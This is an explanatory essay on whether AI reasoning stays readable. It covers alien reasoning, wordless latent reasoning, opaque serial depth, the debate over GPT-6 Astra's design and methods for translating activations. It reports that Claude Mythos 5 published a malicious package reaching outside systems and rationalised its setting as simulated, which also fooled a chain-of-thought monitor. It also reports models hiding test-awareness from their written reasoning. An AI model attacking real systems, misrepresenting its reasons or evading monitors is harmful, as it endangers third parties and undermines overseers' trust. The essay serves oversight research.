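Schulz separates odd language from odd ideas. If a model develops a language that people can't read, he calls this linguistic drift, even if they could translate it with more examples to study. In the terms used for the five kinds of incomprehension, such a text would be untranslated. Alien reasoning is different, and his definition has three main conditions:

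1. The chain of thought uses normal language, without hidden messages or unnecessary new notation.
2. Human experts cannot follow the concepts or understand the chain of reasoning.
3. The unfamiliar concepts help. If the model does just as well after someone removes everything the experts don't understand, the case doesn't count.

Schulz wrote the definition for a prediction market, where people bet on when a case will appear, so he also excludes artificial examples. The reasoning must appear in one of the leading models, either often or at least in particular subjects. It doesn't count if someone prompted the model to reason this way or trained it to do so as a demonstration.

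Without the third condition, a page of nonsense about quantum healing would qualify, since no expert could follow it.

None of the cases above meets the definition. R1-Zero mixed two languages that millions of people read. The words in o3's reasoning that researchers have deciphered stand for familiar things, and nobody has shown that the others help the model. Jose's removal experiment found something like what the third condition requires, but a language model judged how legible the text was, and gibberish fails the first condition anyway. In October 2025 Schulz wrote that no current model had been shown to encode its reasoning to a significant degree unless people had instructed or trained it to, and none of the later evidence described here is a case of alien reasoning.

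That would be more reassuring if outsiders could check for themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic generally keep their models' raw chains of thought private. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Schulz expects alien reasoning only in very capable models, when thinking in ways people can follow starts to hold them back, so the reasoning behind this autumn's mathematical results would be a sensible place to look for it.

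Even a confirmed case of reasoning text drifting away from ordinary language would not show that people could never learn to understand it. Schulz compares reading alien reasoning to a layperson reading a proof in a very abstract area of mathematics for the first time. The layperson knows many of the words but lacks years of background, which some laypeople later acquire.

### Readable text that gives the wrong reason

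A chain of thought can also be clear and still mislead. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes text that is hard to understand from text that leaves out what a reader would need to predict the model's behaviour, and treats the omission as the more pressing problem. It finds that explicitly training models to write informative reasoning helps, though it is unclear how well the improvement survives further training. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) lists post-hoc rationalisation as a separate fault, in which the text justifies an answer the model reached some other way.

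Anthropic examined a serious example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its model Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, its chain of thought repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

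In July Anthropic took those statements largely at face value and reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Several experiments have since changed its assessment, and it has written that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the signs, but during the task it almost always explained them away or ignored whether the systems were real.

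Next, the researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays either way. If believing that everything was simulated had made the attack acceptable to the model, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

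The belief still had some effect. When a line in the record explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. The model may instead have settled on a conclusion because it was convenient, without recognizing that it was doing so.

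Stated beliefs had a clearer influence in another incident, which involved an unreleased research model. The model backed off in every replay when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, and in none when the inserted sentence said that the internet was simulated. Even in plain English, a chain of thought can therefore reveal what drives one model's behaviour but hide what drives another's.

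Anthropic also tested new automated monitors that read chains of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor as well.

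## Reasoning without words, from Coconut to GPT-6 Astra

A model that reasons in odd words still leaves a text for people to study. Latent reasoning, which AI researchers also call neuralese, leaves no text because the model carries its reasoning from step to step in activations. Developers are interested in it partly because long chains of thought are expensive, and partly because a model loses information whenever it writes a word.

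### What a written word leaves out

An ordinary language model produces each word roughly like this:

1. The text so far passes up through the layers, and the last layer produces a list of activations.
2. The model uses this list to give every word in its vocabulary a score.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks one word and adds it to the text.
4. It starts again at the bottom layer, where the new word enters as a fixed list of numbers that is the same whenever that word appears.

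Suppose a model is planning a trip to the airport and gives "train" a probability of 55% and "bus" 40%. If it writes "train", the bottom layer receives the same input as if "train" had a probability of 99%.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A list of 4,096 activations, each 16 bits long, could hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much.

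Both figures are upper limits. The word "America" carries hardly any information after "the United States of" because it is so predictable. Activations can also carry far less than their maximum, since many of them may rise and fall together or make no difference to what the model does next. The 65,536 bits are therefore the most a wordless step could pass on. They don't measure how much it does pass on or how strange the content is.

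An ordinary model also keeps more than the words it has written. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier words. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but it can't move down. The top layers' results can return to the bottom only as a written word, so long reasoning has to go through the text.

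### Two ways to skip the words

Meta's Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", lets a model reason without choosing a word at each step, by feeding its last layer's activations back in as the next input (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). The researchers first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with wordless ones, stage by stage, until only the final answer was in words.

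Hao and colleagues hoped that a wordless step could keep several possibilities open. In a logic puzzle, for example, Nora might be a wug, where every wug is both a dax and a fep, every dax is a blick and every fep is a gorp. To find out whether Nora is a gorp, a model that writes its reasoning must follow either "dax" or "fep" first, and go back if that branch doesn't lead to "gorp". They argued that one set of activations could represent both branches, so Coconut could search them side by side.

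In tests by Meta's researchers, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, solved 97.0% of puzzles of this kind with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) quotes these figures. Coconut did worse than written reasoning on school arithmetic, with 34.1% against 42.9%.

A looped model, or recurrent-depth model, repeats some of its layers before it writes each word. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion weights, in which a block of layers takes its own output as input. The model can run the block up to 50 times, which takes about as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). It did much better on reasoning tasks with more loops, and it needed no special training data. Geiping and colleagues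 call it a proof of concept.

Each extra loop takes time and, in standard implementations, more memory, so there are practical reasons to use few loops. Raschka, who writes guides to how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice to get the depth of a 44-layer model without extra weights.

### Opaque serial depth

Looping a few layers twice is a smaller change than removing the words altogether. To compare such designs, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without an intermediate step that people can read. "Serial" means that each operation needs the result of the one before. A hundred clerks can quickly add up a long column of figures by taking a few lines each, but they can't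 speed up a tax form on which every line depends on the previous one.

Take a model with 80 layers that runs 20 of them four times. The other 60 layers run once, so the depth is

60 + (20 × 4) = 140 layers

before any word appears. Then the model writes a word and the count starts again. The depth stays at 140 whether the chain of thought has ten words or ten thousand.

Coconut's design has no such bound, because the activations at the top go back to the bottom without becoming a word. The depth is roughly the number of wordless steps multiplied by the number of layers, so it grows for as long as the model goes on thinking. For a model with 80 layers the comparison looks like this:

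| Design | Approximate layers between readable words |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80 |
| Looped model, 20 layers run four times | 140 |
| Coconut's design, 6 wordless steps | 480 |
| Coconut's design, 1,000 wordless steps | 80,000 |

The design doesn't limit the number of wordless steps, though a developer could. A model that stored its activations as a private memory and read them later would allow even more unreadable computation, since any amount could have gone into the memory.

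Layers are only a rough unit because one layer can do more than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain of them. Adding four numbers takes two rounds: add them in pairs, then add the two totals. Their smallest worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

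- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and replaces negative results with zero, which takes 2 operations in a row.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and replaces negatives, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. By the same method, the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but is only about 2.6 times as deep, because most of the extra work happens in parallel.

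The hard part is deciding what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a standard that anyone can apply before a model is trained. Roughly, a step counts if it produces text and if the model first learned to use that text by imitating material people can understand. For an ordinary transformer their version of the measure comes to about

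layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

where D is the number of activations per word in each layer and T is the length of the text. With D = 4,096 and T = 131,072, the bracket equals 48 + 17 + 17 = 82. The model with 80 layers then has a depth of 6,560, and looping raises it to 11,480. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues work, found no openly available model with written reasoning that was deeper than 17,000.

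This standard is deliberately lenient. A chain of thought still counts as readable if later training turns it into gibberish, so the measure would miss a model that drifted into phrases like "disclaim illusions". The measure can also overstate depth. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a large depth because it runs a long series of operations that do very little, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the definition.

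### The alarm over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to release. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

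The news was worse because in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to find out what happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, made this point to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, and called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless".

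Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He replied that the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, and that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Astra still writes a chain of thought, although Kahn's article gives the impression that a looped model puts only its final answer into words. The repeated layers run before each word of the chain.

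That reply calmed some fears about Astra itself. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and use many more loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

A factor of two may also be larger than it sounds. The depth of openly available models has grown so slowly that Redwood Research equates doubling it through loops with years of ordinary growth. *What is neuralese?* criticizes OpenAI for publishing nothing that would let outsiders check the figure.

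### Shorter reasoning, and less of it

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, Astra did a task and a second model tried to work out from the chain of thought what Astra had done. For example, the researchers might add a hint to a question and ask the second model whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer.

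Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out evidence the reader needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, much of the gap disappeared for the longer ones, but it remained in two sets of tasks. In one set, on health questions, the researchers added something that shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked unrelated to it. Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so the explanation had partly moved from the chain of thought to the final answer.

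OpenAI also ran Astra with no written reasoning. Astra could do many more tasks this way than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and had no room to show its working. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long people need for it, may have grown about tenfold. That estimate could be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training, but it is clear that the length has increased. When a model can finish a task without writing anything, people have no reasoning to read.

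Why this happened is in dispute. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that the models had simply become more intelligent and that "architecture changes" were not responsible. The system card makes a narrower claim, ruling out architecture with some confidence only as the reason Astra follows instructions about how to write its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI found that this ability increased during training and was associated with the ability to work without written reasoning. Redwood Research calls the cause of the overall decline unclear, and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

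Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 can't show whether depth explains the decline, because the decline happened between Sol and Astra. His statement is true whether Sol was as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, or Sol and Astra are equally deep. Depth doubled just as the reasoning text got shorter in the first case, but it can't explain the change in the second. A better test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and compare what they write.

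OpenAI has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears its design choices. But its explanation is also the more worrying of the two, because companies can remove loops from their next models but are unlikely to make those models less intelligent.

### Pachocki's case in "An Alien Mind"

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) described the wider problem in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. He argues that "AI is grown more than designed", since it comes from repeating a simple training step on an enormous scale. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, as neuroscientists do in brains, but he holds that no description of how it works overall would be fully understandable to people. He also argues that AI is too different from human intelligence for anyone to assume it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would.

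Pachocki thinks this makes alignment mainly a problem of generalisation. A model may behave well in every situation covered in training and then encounter a new one. No satisfactory theory predicts what it will do, so researchers have to observe it. Pachocki thinks the ability to check alignment methods is arguably even more important at present than the methods themselves.

OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the chain of thought. If training rewards only results, a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. This was the main reason OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model from users. If users had seen it, the company would eventually have come under pressure to make it look nice.

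He now sees this bet weakening, for three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, so the line around the unsupervised reasoning blurs.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

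None of these is about loops. If the third is right, models could need words for less and less without any increase in depth. A fixed number of serial steps can't do everything, so there would be some limit, but nobody knows how much a very capable model could do within it.

Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's activations can make up for some of the loss. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. He calls for voluntary slowdowns, shared safety standards and international coordination, but he also sees a strong reason to continue, because people will need capable, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI.

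Despite its title, the essay gives no example of a thought that people could not understand. A model that adds two numbers without writing anything down is harder to monitor than one that shows its working, even though people understand addition. Pachocki's three reasons would apply just as well to a model with entirely human concepts.

### Reading the wordless steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe, at the University of Maryland, examined what wordless steps contain. They used Coconut and a similar method called CODI to train small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights. Each model had six wordless steps to solve a school arithmetic problem or one of two kinds of logic puzzle.

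Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut the reasoning short to see whether the models needed it. On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no wordless steps, whereas comparable models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. The researchers then trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after wordless reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training. Coconut's advantage over an immediate answer vanished, and CODI's fell to at most 0.4 percentage points. The high puzzle scores had probably come from the training, and the side-by-side search that Hao and colleagues proposed was not needed to explain them.

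On arithmetic problems, however, the models did use their wordless steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read these steps by comparing each one's activations with the model's vocabulary, as a model normally does to choose a word, and listing the ten closest entries. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected solution is 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The closest entries at successive steps included 30, then 40, then 70.

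Across the four models, the researchers found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, but for only 24% to 36% of those answered wrongly. As a check, they also looked for solutions to unrelated problems, and even the best of five was found only 2% to 8% of the time.

These figures depend on a generous rule that let the search take numbers from the question as well as from the wordless steps. Without the question's numbers, three of the four models showed a complete solution in only 8% to 17% of correct answers. They mostly seemed to store results like 30 and 40 rather than the numbers that went into them, which is sensible because the original numbers are still in the question.

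The search also required the solution in advance, so it would not help with a hard problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a second method on 460 problems. They guessed what calculation each step represented, then changed a number in the question to see whether the step changed accordingly. For instance, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords, the step that read 30 should now read 40. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, this produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when one of three such changes had to work, and for 67% when all three did. The share fell by up to 49 percentage points when Coconut ran on the larger Llama model, but CODI's share hardly changed with model size.

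The reasoning was not in words, but wherever it could be translated, it was ordinary arithmetic. Where translation failed, the translation method may have been too crude. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the successful translations may partly reflect how the models were trained, because both training methods use solutions written out step by step. A model that had reasoned without words from the beginning would be less likely to follow the human method. These were also tiny models doing school arithmetic, and the wordless reasoning of a model that proves new theorems may not be as easy to read.

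### Asking companies to publish the depth

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models regularly and to let outsiders verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. A company can abandon an unreadable design more easily before it has built products around it.

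Companies guard their designs closely, so Redwood Research suggests a check that wouldn't reveal them. Outside evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false figures. A company could publish its model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's, with both calculated the same way. Readers would then learn that a new model was, say, three times as deep as Gemma 3, but not how it worked.

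The proposal also asks companies to publish how they would trade readability against performance, and to give outside experts access to their evidence about it, perhaps every six months. Depth doesn't measure improvement within a fixed number of steps, so Redwood Research suggests also measuring how fast a model's ability without written reasoning grows compared with its overall ability. That would cover Pachocki's third reason, which the depth figure would miss.

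Depth has the advantage that a company can calculate it before training begins, while it can still choose another design. If OpenAI had published verified figures for Sol and Astra, outsiders could also have seen in September whether depth had risen between them. They would still have needed an experiment to find out whether greater depth was why Astra wrote less.

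## Translating a network's internal states into human concepts

When a model reasons without writing anything down, people can follow it only by translating its activations. Pachocki hopes that monitors with access to activations can make up for some of what readers lose as chains of thought get shorter. That will work only if most of what a model represents has an equivalent in human terms, and if people can tell an accurate translation from one that merely sounds right.

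### Concepts as directions

Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's chess concepts by assuming that each one was a direction, meaning a list of numbers that turns a layer's activations into a score. Experiments on language models support this assumption for at least some concepts. In one experiment described by Pierucci and colleagues, researchers found a direction for refusal. The model refused requests much less often when they removed this direction from its activations, and more often when they added it.

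Other concepts have more complicated shapes. Some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle and use the circle for calculations like "four days after Friday". A search for straight directions could miss such a structure or find only pieces of it.

A network can also represent more concepts than it has activations. With two activations there is room for only two directions at right angles, but three can share the space if they point 120 degrees apart:

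(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first concept is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is the right answer. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as few concepts are present at once. With superposition, a single activation usually helps represent many concepts, so researchers learn little by studying activations one at a time.

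A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the overlapping concepts again. It has a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature and each a is the strength with which it is present. In the simplest version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

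‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| + …)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. After training, a person or another model names a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is easy to choose if those texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but other features can be difficult to name. The dictionary may also omit a concept for no obvious reason.

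### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic has tried letting language models write the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system with two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one list of activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
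2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original list.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The accuracy of the reconstruction gives a measure of how much the words lost:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

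A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average list would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 10 between the lists of activations and their mean, and 3 between the rebuilt lists and the originals, the score is 0.7. The Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.4 before this joint training and 0.6 to 0.8 after it, so the descriptions still lost roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the variation. The lost part could be exact wording, random noise or something that no sentence can express, and it isn't possible to tell which from the score.

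These partial translations have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user's text gave any good reason to, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

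NLAs can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers looked for similar signs in 16 sets of tests. In ten of them, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test for more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned one in its own text. The researchers couldn't directly check what the model believed, so they also rewrote eleven sets of test questions to seem more realistic. Signs of suspicion became less common or stayed level in every set.

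But the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that did not appear in the text. Statements are more often true when they concern the general theme or recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and confirm anything important by another method.

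A deeper difficulty is that a false description can still produce an accurate reconstruction. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could share a private code, as two spies might use "the roses are late" to mean that a ship has sailed. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information was in the meaning of the sentences, not in a pattern of letters. But these tests don't rule out a code like the spies', which also relies on the meaning of the sentence and would survive translation.

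*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct a model's internal states accurately from implausible statements. Before the joint training, an NLA learns from examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about as it reads a text. When the experimenters replaced these guesses with implausible statements, an NLA for a small open model reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The score therefore measures how much information the words carry, but not whether a person who takes them literally will receive it.

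Translating a network's internal states takes a lot of computation. If each token of the original requires 500 tokens of description, a 10,000-token conversation would require 5 million. Researchers translate selected passages instead, so most of the model's activity would remain unread even if every description were true.

### Thoughts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also at Anthropic, use single words instead of descriptions. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Suppose that increasing one activation by 0.01 raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.03 on average. The slope is then 3. A table of slopes like this is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculate one for the effect of each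 middle layer on the last layer, and average it over 1,000 texts. They then use it to convert activations into word scores:

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations, J is the averaged table, and W is the step that any language model uses to turn its last layer into word scores. The full version also rescales the numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had compared activations with the vocabulary directly. That works less well in earlier layers because the format of the activations changes from layer to layer, and J corrects for this change.

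The averaging separates words the model could output from words it is about to output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in the activations and change nothing else, the model's answer changes from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of replacement produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

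The lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues call it, is the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Yet this small share has most of the influence on what a model reports about its thoughts. The researchers split the activations for a concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it, with the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainder, adjusted to the same strength.

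This is a reason not to read too much into the NLA's score. If 7% of the variance can carry nearly everything a model can report about a concept, the 20–40% that an NLA loses might contain nothing important or something essential.

Some of the information a model represents outside the J-space is also ordinary by human standards. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represented the language somewhere that the replacement didn't reach. It used this information to continue the passage but couldn't report it from there. Similarly, most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball",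 but couldn't state the rule.

When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each word, the model still wrote fluently, and its scores on classification and simple factual questions barely changed. But its accuracy on questions that required unstated intermediate steps fell almost to zero under the strongest form of suppression. The features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and other routine processing.

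*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, agrees that the method is finding something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact explanations. A more basic obstacle to finding strange concepts is that the lens has directions only for single tokens in the vocabulary, so a concept without a word can appear only as a scatter of roughly related words, or not at all.

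### Whether the methods supply the concepts

All of these methods introduce human concepts at some point. Researchers who look for a refusal direction choose the concept in advance, while whoever names an autoencoder's features chooses the concepts afterwards. An NLA starts from Claude's guesses, and the Jacobian lens can output only words people already use. Pierucci and colleagues' objection that search methods favour familiar concepts therefore applies to all of them.

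Experiments that change the activations answer half of this objection. If "spider" were only a label researchers had projected onto meaningless numbers, replacing the "spider" activations with "ant" ones would not reliably change the model's answer from eight legs to six. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with whole sentences. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made it much more likely to give an odd number. The edit did not specify which kind of number to choose, so the model must have worked that out from the change in what it expected.

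The familiar concepts are therefore really there, but finding them doesn't show that the models contain nothing else. In early experiments without Claude's guesses, some NLAs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Readable English comes from the starting examples and a penalty for drifting away from them, rather than from the search for an accurate reconstruction. Nobody knows whether the garbled text conveyed anything that English could not.

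A less biased search could start with the information that the translation leaves out. Researchers could replace a model's activations with ones rebuilt from a description and see which abilities get worse. Losing only the ability to recall exact wording would be uninteresting. But if the model lost a skill and nobody could say what information that skill required, the missing information would be a good place to look for xeno-representations.

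### Whether capable systems arrive at the same concepts

Some researchers expect most of a model's concepts to be familiar to people because they think the structure of the world leads any capable learner to the same concepts.

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, describes abstractions in terms of information that matters at a distance. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but someone in the next room needs only a few summaries, such as the temperature and pressure. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries like these, that human concepts largely correspond to them, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones. If so, alignment would be much easier, because a machine would already have the concepts people use to say what they want.

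A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that the world has useful abstractions from the stronger claim that it has only one set of them. Rival scientific schools often describe the same phenomenon in different but useful ways, which counts against the stronger claim. The hypothesis could therefore be partly right, and a machine might still learn useful concepts that differ from ours.

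The best-known version of the convergence idea for neural networks is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of the real things outside. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene. The paper suggests three reasons for convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on many tasks leaves fewer options. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which narrows the options further.

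To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions and counted shared neighbours:

1. For each picture, find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly.
2. For its caption, find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
3. Count how many of the ten belong to the same picture–caption pairs, and divide by ten.

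Language models that predicted text better tended to share more neighbours with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether network size had distorted such results. Some measures give higher scores to networks with more activations per layer, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so deeper models are more likely to score high by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, measured how much similarity remained, and used that amount as the new zero point.

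They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. One global measure compares the distances among all the pictures with the distances among all the captions. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Similarly, the London Underground map correctly shows which station comes next on each line but distorts the distances between stations. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on neighbours but not on distances, and name their version after Plato's student Aristotle.

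Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on the original 1,024 pictures, which means 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest thing to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models match the two. In a huge one, the vision model might match the photograph to a car taken from the same angle, while the language model might match its caption to one about the same make of car. Pairs of models that both worked with pictures, or both with text, kept their agreement as the collection grew.

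Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because their tests differ in difficulty. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer together than the ten nearest among 1,024, so they are much harder to match. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the agreement stays roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed most of the global trend, showing that it can remove a trend because of how it handles the best match across layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore unsettled whether models are converging on distances as well as neighbours. The studies agree on the weaker result that models trained on pictures and models trained on text sort the world into broadly similar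 categories.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

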